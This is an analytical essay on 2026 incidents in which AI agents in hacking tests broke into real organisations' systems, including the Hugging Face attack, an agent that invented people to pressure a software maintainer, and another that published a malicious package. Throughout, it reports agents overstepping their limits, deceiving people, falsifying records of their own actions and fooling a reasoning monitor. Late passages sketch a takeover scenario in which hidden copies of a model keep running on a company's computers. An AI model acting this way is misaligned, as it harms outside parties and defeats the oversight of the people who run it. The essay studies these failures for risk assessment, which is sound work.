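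Cheating rates vary a great deal with the task. Rogero quotes the same METR report as finding that Claude Opus 4.6, the model the BBC names in the gym case, tried to cheat in about 80 per cent of attempts at an early version of MirrorCode, a test in which agents must recreate a complex program without seeing its code. The figure shows that the model would readily overstep limits in one demanding setting, which makes Bird's story more credible. It doesn't explain the cancelled booking, because the MirrorCode tasks had a hidden scoring guide that an agent could gain from stealing, and the gym case had no equivalent.

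Every model in AISI's analysis of its hacking tests tried to cheat at least some of the time, but more capable models didn't clearly try more or less often. AISI infers that the details of each model's training matter a good deal. In one test, which a configuration mistake had made impossible, the agent wrote and ran code on an outside internet service to try to get into AISI's own systems, and set off a security alert. It did no damage, because those systems were well built. The July attack was similar but larger, and it also involved an unsolvable task.

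All of these agents were taking tests, mostly in programming or hacking. Developers also do a lot of their training in these areas, because that is where they can most easily check results automatically. There is much less evidence from ordinary use. Rogero cites a study of real programming sessions by the research organisation Transluce, which found high rates of agents exaggerating their success or weakening the checks on their work, and judged nearly 2 per cent of sessions to contain a severe case. So the behaviour does occur outside tests, but these were still programming sessions, and exaggerating one's success is very different from breaking into a stranger's account.

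Researchers would need a large sample of everyday errands, including uneventful ones, to estimate how often an assistant would do what Bird's did. They would also need to know in how many of those errands the agent came across a gap it could exploit. None of these studies has that data. The laboratory rates could overstate the everyday rate, because researchers choose tasks that invite cheating and sometimes leave no honest way to succeed. They could also understate it, because testers have the full logs and ordinary users mostly see only the final message. Bird found out about the cancellation because the agent told him.

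## Whether an agent can know the rule and break it

The program that steered the CoastRunners boat had no representation of a rule against going in circles. An LLM agent, by contrast, can write that an action is forbidden and then take it. This difference is the strongest argument for calling the 2026 incidents a new kind of failure, but it holds only if the agent knew, when it crossed a limit, that the limit applied.

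Suppose that a human assistant with Bird's login cancels the stranger's booking. He may not know the rule, because nobody has told him that other members' bookings are off limits. He may mistakenly think, for example, that he is working on a practice copy of the website, where the bookings belong to nobody. Or he may know that the booking is real and not his to cancel, and cancel it anyway. Telling him the rule would help only if he didn't know it, and proving that the site was live would help only if he thought it was a copy. If he knowingly broke the rule, neither would tell him anything new.

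### Real companies in a simulated test

After OpenAI disclosed the attack on Hugging Face, Anthropic searched its own hacking tests for anything similar. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), published on 30 July, covers 141,006 test runs in which a Claude model could have reached the internet. In six of them, a model broke into the systems of a real organisation. Four of the six affected the same organisation, so Anthropic counted three incidents.

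In each test, the model's task was to break into a fictional company's computers and retrieve a hidden piece of text. The prompt described the environment as a simulation with no internet access, but set no limits on where the model could look. The machines were actually online because of a misunderstanding between Anthropic and Irregular, the outside firm that built the tests. The models ran without the classifiers that guard the public versions, though they had received their usual safety training.

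Claude Opus 4.7 was looking for a fictional company that shared its name with a real website. In all four of its runs, the model eventually wrote that the system it had reached was real, but it never stopped for that reason. It got into a database containing several hundred rows of the real company's data, which Anthropic considered the most serious impact of the three incidents.

Claude Mythos 5 planned to publish a malicious software package on a public registry, expecting the fictional company to install it. Early on, it wrote that on the real internet this would be an attack, "NOT okay, and surely not the intended solution". It then persuaded itself that the internet it could see was simulated, partly because the year on the computers was 2026. The package was available for about an hour and ran on 15 real systems. One of those systems leaked login details, which the model used to get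 further into a security company's systems.

An unreleased research model lost contact with its assigned target and began attacking other systems, which it took to be part of the exercise. It later concluded that it had broken into a real company, and it stopped.

Anthropic concluded in July that the incidents were "closer to a harness and operational failure than a model alignment failure". By its account, the models acted on a false belief. They thought, "arguably reasonably", that the real systems were simulated, because Anthropic had told them so.

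The verdict never fitted Opus 4.7, which correctly recognised the most important fact, that the company was real, and continued in all four runs. Anthropic explained that the model had assumed the company was part of the challenge, but described such reasoning in only two of the runs. A mistaken belief about permission is still a false belief, but the model formed this one itself. Although the prompt stated that there was no internet, nobody had told the model that a real company had agreed to be attacked. The open connection explains how the model could reach the company, but not why it continued after recognising that the company was real.

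Anthropic has since withdrawn the verdict. *Improving our alignment and security efforts*, published on 31 August, attributes the incidents to a failure of operational security and two alignment issues. In a much longer assessment in September, Anthropic conceded that it should not have made such strong claims about Claude's beliefs "based solely on what Claude said it believed". It now attributes the incidents to biased reasoning, in which the models interpreted evidence to justify continuing, and to recklessness, a willingness to continue a task even when this could cause harm. The company also disclosed a fourth incident, from January, which its first search had missed. It involved an early version of Opus 4.6 and brought the total to seven runs. A wider search of about 481 million transcripts found nothing else as severe.

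Even so, Anthropic does not regard the incidents as "a new kind of misalignment". It had reported milder forms of both faults before. In one business test, Claude Fable 5 found reasons to join in price-fixing after describing the practice as unethical. This is a fair reason to deny that the summer's incidents were the first of their kind, but Anthropic is comparing Claude models only with other recent Claude models. Language models as a group may still fail in a new way, since a boat-racing agent could not have reasoned its way into breaking a rule.

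### What changed when the evidence changed

To find out what caused the models' behavior, Anthropic's researchers altered part of a run's record up to a chosen point and had the model continue from there many times. They could then count how often the alteration changed what the model did. This method doesn't depend on the model's own explanations being honest.

Separate copies of Mythos 5, shown each piece of evidence from the run on its own, judged 79 per cent of it to come from real systems. During the run, the model plainly called the evidence real at only 1 per cent of its steps. So it could recognise evidence of real systems, but it interpreted that evidence differently once it was committed to a plan.

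The researchers also interrupted the run at many points to ask the model whether its actions might affect real systems. Soon after it decided to publish the package, the model acknowledged in about 88 per cent of its answers that they might. About 180 steps later the figure was about 15 per cent, and by the time it published, close to zero. Evidence that the internet was real accumulated throughout the run, which ought to have weakened an honest mistake, but the model's mistaken belief grew stronger.

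In the most informative experiment, the researchers went back to the moment just before the model committed itself and made the signs of a real internet more obvious. The share of continuations in which the model wrote that the target might be real rose from about 11 to 88 per cent, but the share in which it acted outside its test environment stayed at about 45 per cent. Only a blunt statement that the machine was on the public internet changed the model's behaviour. After that, it never published the package by its original route, though in 22 per cent of continuations it looked for a simulated way to do so.

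Mythos 5 knew the limit, since it had written that such an attack would not be okay. Thinking the internet was simulated doesn't fully explain why it went ahead, because strong hints that the internet was real should then have held it back at least a little. But it wasn't simply overriding the limit, since it stopped once it was certain the internet was real. It behaved like someone who buys a bicycle that is probably stolen and would refuse only if the seller admitted the theft.

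That reading needs some caution, because the hints may have changed what the model mentioned more than what it believed. When the researchers later asked the model whether its actions might affect real people or systems, it acknowledged this in 17 per cent of cases with the hints and 10 per cent without them, a difference that could be due to chance.

The other two models responded differently to the same treatment. Opus 4.7 attacked much less often when the researchers added clues that nobody had authorised the attack, so it had apparently attacked partly because it assumed it had permission. That belief about the scope of its task was false, and it was careless, because the model almost never checked.

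The research model's decision to stop now seems less reassuring than it did in July, when Anthropic thought it might mean that newer models behave better. When the researchers replayed the run from the point where the model recognised the company, it backed off within ten steps only 5.5 per cent of the time. When they replaced the company's name with an invented one, it never did. The model may have stopped because it knew the company was real, but in most replays that knowledge did not stop it within ten steps.

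The company ran these experiments on its own products and relied heavily on other language models to classify the results. The replays also begin partway through a run, so a model may just be continuing the misconduct already in its record. METR has signed an initial eight-week agreement to investigate all four incidents independently.

### Out of scope, and carrying on

The agents that attacked Hugging Face come closer to knowingly overriding a limit. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026), which reports the findings of the METR and Redwood investigation, confirms that OpenAI's instructions told each agent to use one specified vulnerability and warned that any other approach would fail. About 700 agents still joined the attack. At its height, more than 90 per cent of the agents active on their message board took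 part.

The investigators checked a sample of transcripts for signs that the agents knew they were doing something unintended. The agents often wrote that they were, and none concluded that attacking Hugging Face was part of its task. "The user only authorizes target server, not HF infra," one wrote. Mythos 5 had excused its actions by claiming that the internet was simulated. One of OpenAI's agents instead argued that the task was impossible and its peers were already attacking, which presupposes that the attack needed an excuse.

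A few agents held back. One recognised another agent's activity as malicious and decided to stay out of it. Another refrained from restarting or deleting Hugging Face's machines because of the ethical risk, but went on using stolen credentials. A third wanted to email the owner of a private dataset to ask for access. It consulted the message board first, and dropped the idea when another agent objected that this would be an attempt to manipulate a real person. Such scruples only rarely changed what the agents did. Between three and six agents considered alerting a human to what was happening, but none did.

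The investigation also corrected the early story that the agents were trying to steal the answers. Within hours of setting up the message board, they had worked out how to produce the correct answers themselves. They didn't simply submit them, because they had read the paper describing ExploitGym and had come to believe that a grader would read the record of their work and reject any answer obtained by the wrong method. They attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn about this grader, although the early story was partly right. An automated analysis of 100 agents that joined in the busiest hour found that 97 were interested in the grader and 89 in solutions or records of earlier attempts. It classed the grader as the main motive for about 60 of them and solutions or records for about 30.

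With no such check in place, the agents could have earned full marks by handing in the answers they already had. A program that responded only to the score, like the one steering the boat, would have found this out by trying it. These agents instead spent days looking for ways to make a forbidden answer look legitimate. At least a fifth showed a clear interest in tampering with the records of their own actions, and about 7 per cent falsified small parts of those records as experiments. The rule about permitted methods therefore had a large effect on what the agents did, but mostly by leading them to look for ways round it.

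The agents got their expectation of a penalty from reading. It was wrong, so nothing that happened during the test could have taught it to them. A reinforcement learner, in contrast, comes to expect no points for a blocked move only after trying it. This difference counts against the possible objection that the agents, like such a learner, represented only a penalty.

The finding that the agents knew they were out of scope is based on between 10 and 30 of roughly 1,300 transcripts, which is less evidence than the rest of the report draws on. The investigators relied on GPT-5.6 Sol, the model behind about 5 per cent of the attackers, for most of the reading. They caught it making errors and adopting the viewpoint of the agents it was reading about, and they could not rule out that it had misled them. The other 95 per cent of the agents ran on OpenAI's research model, which the investigators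 could not question, so they could not repeat the attack with the evidence altered, as Anthropic had done.

A rival explanation is that some agents had a false belief about who was entitled to direct them. A researcher pointed out that training had taught the agents to collaborate with other agents in some situations, so they may have taken requests on the message board for instructions. Some did treat the board as an authority, reporting problems to it that they might have reported to people. But this explanation doesn't cover the agents that started the attack, and it doesn't fit well with some agents' statements that only the user could authorise a target.

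### Invented people and a real maintainer

In late July, Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) found a case in its own testing. According to its *Incident Report*, AISI had run a hacking challenge 122 times with seven models, deliberately giving them internet access and switching off the developers' classifiers. In 10 of the runs, agents took a total of 19 unsanctioned actions directed at real people or organisations. Mythos 5, which was used in 43 of the 122 runs, took 17 of these actions, and GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two in a single run.

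Most of the 19 belonged to one agent's sustained effort to get malicious code into a public software project, so they shouldn't be counted as 19 separate decisions. The agent invented several people and used them to press the project's human maintainer to accept the code. When somebody challenged it in public, it edited its earlier activity to look harmless and considered returning under a new name. The maintainer rejected the code, and the institute found no evidence that the effort caused harm.

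Disguising something as harmless seems to require some grasp of how it looks to others, though Wilke's digital organisms are a reason not to assume this. But evolution shaped their trick over many generations in which hiding their speed was an advantage, while the agent composed its disguise for one conversation with one maintainer. It is therefore reasonable to infer that the agent was keeping track of the maintainer's suspicion.

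Covering its tracks doesn't show that the agent knew the maintainer was real, since someone playing the attacker in a training exercise would do the same. AISI cannot say when the agent understood that it was acting in the real world, and describes the evidence so far as mixed. No one had told the agent to leave outsiders alone, because it wasn't clear to AISI that models with alignment training needed to be told. In some runs, a faulty prompt led the agent to believe that the challenge could not be solved within its limits, but in others it overstepped even though it had everything it needed to solve the challenge as intended.

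Melanie Mitchell, a computer scientist at the Santa Fe Institute, sees this as the old problem of reward hacking. "You ask an AI system to hack, and it hacks," she told Scientific American for *AI agents went rogue again*. That explains why the agents were attacking something, but it is less convincing for the runs in which a permitted solution was available. Marius Hobbhahn replied in the same article that agents from several developers keep choosing unauthorised routes when those routes look useful, although the developers have strong commercial reasons to prevent it. Someone could accept both descriptions of what the agents did without deciding what the agents knew.

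### Whether written reasoning shows knowledge

Most of the evidence that these agents knew they were breaking a rule comes from their chains of thought, the text a model writes while it works towards an action. A sceptic can say that this is only more output. A language model produces plausible text, as Newport stresses, and human writing is full of people who see that something is wrong, hesitate and do it anyway. Because such sentences often appear together, a model may write that an attack is out of scope and then write that it should continue. It might have attacked even if it had written nothing.

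The sceptic can also point out that such text is often unreliable. Mythos 5 acknowledged possible harm in 13 per cent of its answers to Anthropic's researchers, but in 27 per cent when told that its operators would not read the answer. When it admitted some chance of harm and the researchers asked why it was continuing, it took back the admission in 56 per cent of cases and stopped or scaled back in only 7 per cent. Anthropic also tested a new automated monitor that reads chains of thought for signs of dangerous conduct. The monitor missed the Mythos incident because the model's text led it to treat the targets as simulated.

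The usual defence is functional, meaning that it judges knowledge by its effect on behaviour. A driver who knows that a bridge is closed takes another road, and she would drive across if she learned that it had reopened. We can tell that she has the information and is using it without looking inside her head. By the same standard, an agent knows that its target is real if changing that information changes what the agent does.

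Anthropic's research model passes this test, because changing the start of its reasoning changed whether it went ahead with an attack. It backed off every time when the researchers began its reasoning with a statement that the situation was real, 14 per cent of the time when they used a neutral opening, and never when they began with a statement that the internet was simulated.

A sceptic will object that the result was inevitable, because a language model continues whatever text it is given. A sentence that researchers insert can steer the model even if the sentences it writes itself don't report what is steering it. This is right, but the experiment still shows that information about the target can control what an LLM agent does, so such agents can use facts about a limit in a way that the boat could not. It doesn't show that any particular transcript accurately explains why an agent acted,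 which needs separate evidence.

There is one small reason to trust the Hugging Face agents' transcripts. The agents worked hard to falsify the records of their actions but showed no interest in falsifying their reasoning, and one speculated that its thoughts might not be logged. If they believed that, they weren't writing those thoughts to impress a reader. Their written reasoning could still be wrong about why they acted as they did, as people often are about their own actions.

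The functional standard has a more serious problem with agents that knowingly break a rule, which is the case it is supposed to settle. A thief who knows that stealing is illegal would take the same bicycle if taking it were legal. Because changing what he knows about the law doesn't change whether he takes the bicycle, a simple version of the test would imply that he doesn't know the law. The test should also consider the rest of his behavior. If taking the bicycle were legal, he wouldn't wait until dark or file off the serial number. When people break a rule they know, that knowledge still affects what they hide, what they make excuses for, and which worse things they decline to do. The Hugging Face agents showed all three effects.

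### Tests that could decide

The three conditions lead to different predictions about what the agent will do when an investigator changes the situation and runs it again. The table assumes that a merely ignorant or mistaken agent would respect the limit if it knew the facts.

| Change to the situation | Ignorant of the limit | Falsely believes the limit doesn't apply | Overrides the limit |
|---|---|---|---|
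| State the limit plainly | Stops | Continues | Continues |
| Prove that the target is real and has not consented | Continues | Stops | Continues |
| Give genuine permission for the act | Continues as before | Continues as before | Continues, but stops hiding it and making excuses |

Opus 4.7 fits the column for a false belief fairly well. Mythos 5 doesn't fit any column, since it stopped for proof but not for strong evidence. The Hugging Face agents appear to belong in the last column, because they had been told the limit and wrote that the target was outside it. But nobody has made any of these changes and run the agents again, and OpenAI told the investigators that the research model was no longer available even to its own staff. Researchers could still test GPT-5.6 Sol in a sealed copy of the same situation, though it was only a small minority of the attackers and the result might not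 hold for the rest.

Researchers can also look for knowledge inside the model by trying to work out what the numbers it computes as it runs stand for. In its system card for Mythos 5, Anthropic reported that when the model took reckless or destructive actions for a user, analyses of this kind indicated that it was "aware that these actions are transgressive" at the time. In the September assessment, Mythos 5 explicitly called its surroundings simulated at 234 of its steps. At 44 of those, a tool that translates internal activity into words produced a description implying that the surroundings were real. Anthropic calls this weak evidence because the tool's descriptions can be fabricated.

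Even with a more reliable tool, researchers might find a representation of "this is not allowed" that has no influence on what the model does, just as a person can remember a rule without thinking of it at the time. To show that the representation matters, they would have to strengthen or suppress it and see whether this changed how the agent broke the rule or concealed doing so.

An Anthropic experiment suggests that the answer may vary even within one agent's run. Shortly before Mythos 5 took a harmful action, the researchers reminded it not to touch any system its task didn't name. It stopped 90 per cent of the time when the reminder came immediately before its next step, but only 40 per cent of the time when it had taken three more steps since, although it could still read the reminder. The other two models in the July incidents showed the same pattern. A human assistant who cancels a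 stranger's booking three minutes after being told not to has either forgotten the rule or decided to ignore it. Mythos 5 still had the instruction, and nothing in the experiment indicates that it decided to disobey. The instruction had less effect as the model's own work accumulated after it, which neither the boat's ignorance nor the thief's defiance describes very well.

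## What the answer changes in judging the risk

Insurers and regulators need to estimate how often agents will break into other people's systems and how much damage they will do, without waiting for researchers to settle what an agent knows when it crosses a limit. They usually start with the record of earlier cases, and the argument over whether this kind of failure is new is partly about how much of that record still applies.

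### When more of the same stops being safe

Joshua Saxe thinks that the July test was routine and that the models had changed. He is describing a difference in degree, since the models had become better at something they already did. Even so, he told Scientific American that he expects people to look back on the attack as an "inflection point in AI safety".

Raghavan and Schneier (2026), in *AIs as Modern Genies*, also see a change of degree, because AI carries out requests faster and fewer people have to agree to them first. But another difference they mention sounds more like a change of kind. Software usually fails by freezing or crashing, while agents increasingly fail by continuing to act. In one of their examples, an agent doing a routine task at a company ran into a problem and ended up deleting the company's database and all its backups. This kind of failure is unfamiliar to people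 who run ordinary business software, but not to people who study machine learning. The CoastRunners boat, for example, kept going while on fire because it was earning points.

Past experience can be a bad guide even when the difference is only one of degree. A lorry is just a heavier vehicle than a car, but it can bring down a bridge that cars have crossed safely for years. Known physics explains the collapse, but the cars' crossings were poor evidence that the bridge would hold a lorry.

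Searching for a way to finish a task can have a similar threshold. Suppose that each possible route to a goal independently has a 1 per cent chance of being illegitimate but effective. An agent that examines n routes then has a probability of 1 − 0.99ⁿ of finding at least one such route. The figures below are illustrative. The last column also assumes that the agent uses such a route one time in ten when it finds one.

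| Routes examined | Chance of meeting at least one | Chance of using one |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 10% | 1% |
| 100 | 63% | 10% |
| 500 | 99% | 39% |

An agent that gives up after trying 10 routes will nearly always look harmless. An agent that is just as willing to cheat but tries up to 500 routes will cheat in more than a third of its tasks. An assessor who knew only the first agent would badly underestimate the risk from the second, even though the mechanism is the same.

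The independence assumption matters because flaws in real software come in clusters. If one website in 100 accepted every forbidden request and the other 99 accepted none, an agent working on a single site would have a 1 per cent chance of meeting a flaw, however long it searched. The table also leaves out honest solutions. Suppose another 20 per cent of routes are honest and work, and the agent takes the first working route it finds. It will then cheat in at most about 5 per cent of tasks (1 in 21), however long it is willing to search. If no honest route works, the same agent will almost certainly cheat in the end. The July agents' trouble was concentrated in unsolved tasks, as one would expect from this arithmetic. Greater capability can therefore reduce the risk when it lets an agent succeed honestly where it used to fail.

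Abilities can also change abruptly between models. In December 2026, AISI published results from Zero Energy, a simulated company network with strong defences. According to Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026), GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra took control of the target systems in every run they completed, while GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time. GPT-6.2 Astra's median run cost $168. The simulated company had no security staff to respond, and a misconfigured router gave the models a better starting position than AISI intended. The UK's National Cyber Security Centre warned against treating the test as proof that AI can reliably break into any well-defended organisation. Even so, testing the network only against Sol would not have shown that the Astra models could take control of it.

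### One model run 1,200 times

Ajeya Cotra, one of the three people who investigated the July attack, sees it as a major warning. In a personal essay, she compared it with typical reward hacks from six months earlier, in which a single agent might edit a test or open an answer file. In July, more than 1,000 agents worked on shared projects that outlasted any one agent's run. Some volunteered to risk failing their own tasks so others could learn from the result.

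Cotra thinks the attack is more than halfway from those earlier cheats to a full AI takeover that begins inside an AI company. After another jump of this size, agents might try hard to keep a hidden group of copies running on the company's computers. She expects they will probably be able to do so within about six months, though she doesn't predict a takeover by then. The hidden group could recruit newer models and weaken the systems meant to detect it, while the company handed more of its work to AI. Later agents might also be better at hiding what they do, so she doubts people will get another warning as clear as this one.

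Cotra's comparison is useful because it identifies increases in the number of agents, their cooperation, the length of their projects and their deceptiveness. But "more than halfway" is hard to defend, since nobody has a way to measure the distance to a takeover. She also compares a typical cheat from early in the year with the most severe incident of the summer, which will show a jump even if typical behaviour hasn't changed. The agents were still trying to get a test result, and she acknowledges that they weren't trying very hard to be sneaky.

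Eryk Salvaggio objects to the headcount in his essay for Cybernetic Forests, writing that "1,200 agents" means one model run 1,200 times. There were actually two models, but one accounted for about 95 per cent of the agents. The copies' outputs vary, but only within the range their shared training allows. So when 700 agents join an attack, that doesn't amount to 700 independent judgments that it is a good idea. Salvaggio writes that running 1,000 agents can provide 1,000 chances to catch a mistake, but it can also repeat the same mistake 1,000 times.

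That is a good reply to anyone who imagines machines making a collective judgment, but it isn't necessarily reassuring. Suppose each of 1,000 agents has a 1 per cent chance of breaking into something on a given day. If they err independently, about 10 will break in on a typical day, and there will almost never be a day without a break-in. If they always err together, there will be no break-ins on about 99 days in 100, and all 1,000 agents will break in on the other day. The average is 10 break-ins a day in both cases, but correlated errors make incidents rarer and much larger.

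If harm adds up in proportion to the number of failures, the expected harm is the same whether copies fail together or independently. But if defenders can handle 10 intruders and are overwhelmed by 1,000, correlation can make the expected harm much greater. Correlation also makes a good safety record less informative, because failures that happen together can be separated by long periods without any. It weakens monitoring too. Two monitors that each miss 10 per cent of bad actions will together miss only 1 per cent if their errors are independent, but two copies with the same blind spot will still miss 10 per cent. The main advantage of shared faults is that once developers find and correct one in the model, they can correct it in every copy.

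The correlation in July was only partial, since about 500 of the 1,200 agents on the message board did not join the attack. The board also made the agents' behaviour more alike. Copies of one model that search separately will often try the same things, so they cover less ground than you would expect from their number. But once they can exchange messages, they can all use a login that one of them finds. According to Axios, OpenAI's researchers wiped the first message board while dealing with a server outage, without knowing that it existed, and within two days the agents had found another way to communicate. Salvaggio's point therefore means that fewer independent decisions lay behind the attack, but it doesn't answer Cotra's concern about cooperation.

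### Capability, propensity and exposure

Disagreements about risk are easier to follow when one separates three quantities. Capability is whether an agent can do something, such as exploit a flaw in a booking system. Propensity is how often it does so when it is able to. Exposure is how many opportunities it gets, which depends on how widely people use agents, what they let them reach and how many flaws are there to be found. Roughly,

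expected incidents = opportunities × chance of being able to exploit one × chance of doing so when able.

Suppose people give agents a million errands a day and one errand in 1,000 runs into an exploitable flaw. If the agent can exploit half of these flaws and does so 2 per cent of the time when it can, there will be 1,000 × 0.5 × 0.02 = 10 incidents a day. A new agent might be able to exploit all of them but do so only 1 per cent of the time, which also gives 10 incidents a day. If people also give agents ten times as many errands, there will be 100 incidents a day, even though the new agent is half as likely as the old one to exploit a flaw when it can.

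Each description of the 2026 incidents directs attention to a different part of this product.

| Description | What an assessor is likely to measure first | What that can miss |
|---|---|---|
| A new kind of failure, or a rogue AI | Propensity: how often the model oversteps when it has the chance | Growing use, and flaws in the systems the agent can reach |
| Old specification gaming by a stronger system | Capability: what the model can find and exploit | Whether the model would do it unasked |
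| Plain bad engineering | Exposure: open connections, missing permission checks, absent monitoring | Differences between models in the same conditions |

Simon Willison's reaction to AISI's incident is an example of the last row. He found it "entirely unsurprising" that the agents attacked real targets, given the open internet access and the missing classifiers. Exposure was necessary, because agents with no connection could not have reached anybody. But AISI exposed seven models to similar conditions, and Mythos 5 accounted for nine of the ten runs with unsanctioned actions. The difference between the models must have come from their capability, their propensity or both.

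### Six in 141,006 and ten in 122

Two counts from the summer look like rates an assessor could use. Anthropic's first search found break-ins at real organisations in 6 of 141,006 test runs, or about one in 23,500. AISI found unsanctioned actions in 10 of 122, or about one in 12. Taken at face value, the second rate is about 1,900 times the first.

Most of that difference probably comes from what the two organisations counted. Anthropic included every test run in which it believed Claude could have reached the internet, while AISI included only attempts at a single difficult challenge. Anthropic looked for unauthorised access to real systems, whereas AISI also counted attempts to deceive people.

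AISI's overall rate also depends on which models it tested most. AISI reports that 43 of its 122 runs used Mythos 5 and 35 used GPT-5.6 Sol. The rate was about 21 per cent for Mythos 5, 3 per cent for Sol and zero for the other five models. The runs were also not independent. One agent posted public messages on GitHub, a site where programmers share code, with instructions for reusing its accounts, and later agents found and used them. Four of the six runs in Anthropic's count were attempts at the same test and attacked the same organisation.

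Neither figure measures how often agents do this in everyday use. In both cases, people had told the agents to hack something and had removed safeguards that ordinary customers' models have, which would tend to make the figures too high. Anthropic believes that the misconduct is unlikely in ordinary use, and found that the classifiers on one of its public models would have blocked the three incidents it disclosed in July. AISI says it cannot yet tell how likely such behaviour is elsewhere. Ordinary users also give agents real accounts and rarely read the agents' logs, so some everyday incidents may go unnoticed.

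A very low rate is also hard to establish. To be 95 per cent confident that fewer than one run in a million goes wrong, a tester would need about three million independent runs without an incident. Anthropic's second search covered 481 million transcripts, but they came from its own tests, training and other internal work, so they are weak evidence of how often an assistant that books gym classes would cancel someone else's place.

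### Astra's two records

Testers can learn more about propensity by giving several models the same opportunities in a simulation. AISI did this with GPT-6 Astra before its public release and published the results on 28 September. Help Net Security's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (2026) reports that Astra completed an unsanctioned supply-chain attack in 29.2 per cent of runs, putting malicious code into software that other people rely on. GPT-5.6 Sol did so in 6.3 per cent and the older GPT-5.5 in none. Astra also invented people to deceive developers and used fake accounts to dispute accurate security reviews. The test used no live systems, and AISI switched off the classifiers designed to block such attacks.

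AISI then changed the instructions to limit the task to named local systems. Astra still occasionally completed an attack on the simulated internet. It often asked for permission first, which the two older models never did, and received an automated reply telling it to use its best judgement. Sometimes it treated this as approval, even when it had written that the reply was probably automated. A firm "no" might have stopped some of the attacks, but the test didn't include one.

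The figures reflect skill as well as willingness, because completing an attack takes both. GPT-5.5's score of zero could mean that it never tried or that it tried and failed. AISI considers the main limitation to be that Astra may have noticed signs of a simulation and behaved differently as a result. AISI still thinks Astra might attempt such attacks outside a simulation.

OpenAI's own tests rank the two newer models in the opposite order. OpenAI found Astra significantly less likely than Sol to take harmful actions, such as unauthorised transactions, in realistic browsing and office settings. *GPT-6 Astra Attempts Supply Chain Attacks Against Open Source Maintainers in Testing*, a post by the software security company Socket, quotes another OpenAI result in which Sol went beyond its authorised target 48 per cent of the time and Astra never did. Socket complains that OpenAI's launch announcement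 left out the independent findings that made Astra look worse, although the system card included them.

Both sets of results could be accurate. Astra may be more careful than Sol in an office and less careful in a long hacking exercise with a simulated internet to explore. Sol's results vary just as much with the test. Its misconduct rate was 48 per cent in OpenAI's test and 6.3 per cent in AISI's simulation, and Axios' *AI's alarming new skill* (2026) reports that Sol attempted to cheat in 12.6 per cent of AISI's earlier hacking tests. These tests counted different kinds of misconduct, so saying that a model "oversteps 10 per cent of the time" means little without describing the setting and what counted as overstepping.

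More capable models aren't necessarily more prone to harmful actions. When Anthropic built a simulated version of the Mythos 5 incident, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action in about 80 per cent of runs, while the newer Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 did so in about 30 per cent. The newer models did so only after writing, correctly, that their environment was simulated. The 30 per cent figure may therefore overstate how often they would take such actions against a real company, and Anthropic is cautious about drawing conclusions from it.

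### The Genie coefficient

*Why AI Needs a "Genie Coefficient"* (Schneier and Raghavan, 2026) proposes a measure of the gap between what a user asked an agent to do and what the agent did. It would cover two kinds of behaviour. A "Dionysus" genie, named after the god who granted Midas his wish, misreads the request and might buy a coffee plantation for someone who wanted a cup of coffee. A "golem" genie does what the user wanted but harms others on the way, for example by hacking an airline to book a flight. On Bird's account, his agent was mostly a golem. The measure would exclude ordinary mistakes, such as reporting the wrong quarter's sales, and cases in which an outsider tricks the agent.

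Human judges would have to assess each system by whether it did what a reasonable person would have taken the request to mean. Testers would put agents in sealed copies of real systems that contain tempting shortcuts, and give them some tasks they can't complete honestly. They would run the same model in different harnesses to find out which limits restrain it, since the score is meant to describe the model and harness together. They would judge each system by its worst behaviour, weight failures by the harm they would cause, and mark down agents that avoid trouble by refusing or asking too many questions.

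The scoring rules could easily change which agent looks best. In an invented test of 100 tasks, agent A misreads 15 requests, and each mistake does 1 point of harm. Agent B misreads none but twice cancels strangers' bookings, which does 10 points of harm each time. A has more failures, 15 to 2, but B does more total harm, 20 points to 15, and its worst single act is more harmful, 10 points to 1. An agent that refused all 100 tasks would beat both on all three measures, which is why the proposal includes a penalty for stalling.

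The reasonable-person standard also needs more detail. Almost anyone would reject the cancellation at the gym, but people might disagree about the early bookings, which broke the gym's rules but which Bird apparently accepted. A measure based only on what the user meant would miss cases where a selfish user got exactly what he wanted at a stranger's expense. The reasonable person would have to represent the people an agent affects as well as the user.

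No scored version of the coefficient appears to exist yet, although some tests cover parts of it. EHO Musings' newsletter post *The Genie Problem* (2026) objects that people have been discussing and trying to measure intent since ChatGPT appeared. One recent attempt, *Beyond Oracle Communication* (2026), tests whether agents find out what users have left unsaid. It scores success separately from understanding, because an agent can produce the right result by learning what the user wants, by inferring it correctly or by luck. This test is closer to the Dionysus problem, since an agent that understands its user's wishes may still not respect anyone else's.

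CheatBench, from the nonprofit Center for AI Safety, is closer to the golem problem because it measures how often models take illegitimate shortcuts. IT Brew's *This AI safety org is tracking how each AI model 'cheats'* gives rates from 11 per cent for Claude Opus 5.5 to 78 per cent for Grok. A buyer could reasonably use these large differences to choose between models. But the score doesn't measure how many flaws an agent will encounter in a particular job or how much harm it could do there. Even a good propensity score therefore can't replace an assessment of exposure.

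Running a Genie test would also carry some risk. It would give capable agents real tools, strong temptations and tasks with no honest solution, which would recreate much of the situation OpenAI had in July. The tester would therefore need much better containment than OpenAI had.

### The mistake that each label invites

People who call a failure old may assume it will be as harmless as it was before. AISI admits to a similar mistake. It had judged the risk of giving agents open internet access acceptable with earlier models, and it "did not revisit that judgment quickly enough" as models improved. Anthropic knew about milder forms of the faults behind its own incidents, but its tests before release did not show that they could become so severe. It had never tried a hacking exercise that had no permitted solution and gave mixed signs of whether it was real or simulated. Anthropic still denies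 that this is a new kind of misalignment, but says the incidents changed its view of how severe the consequences of known faults can be.

Calling the failure new can lead an assessor to ignore decades of evidence. An assessor who counted only incidents from 2026 onward would have a few serious ones, most of them from hacking tests, and might conclude that only models told to hack pose this danger. But the older cases involved a boat race, a toy brick and an electronic circuit, so the tendency to exploit gaps doesn't depend on being told to hack. Those cases also suggest where to look for trouble, such as tasks with no easy honest solution and limits that designers assumed but didn't enforce.

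AISI concluded from its tests of Astra that information about past incidents is valuable for assessing new models. But it added that a full assessment also requires finding failures that no earlier model has shown, and that how to find them is an urgent and open technical question.

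## What the answer changes in repair, training and responsibility

Several measures could have saved the gym member's place without anyone settling why the agent acted as it did. The software supplier could have made its server check who was cancelling a booking. Bird could have set limits or approved each step himself. Anthropic could have trained the model to leave strangers' bookings alone. The threat of legal blame might have made any of the three more careful. Each measure rests on a different view of where the fault lies and would have left part of the danger in place.

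### One missing check

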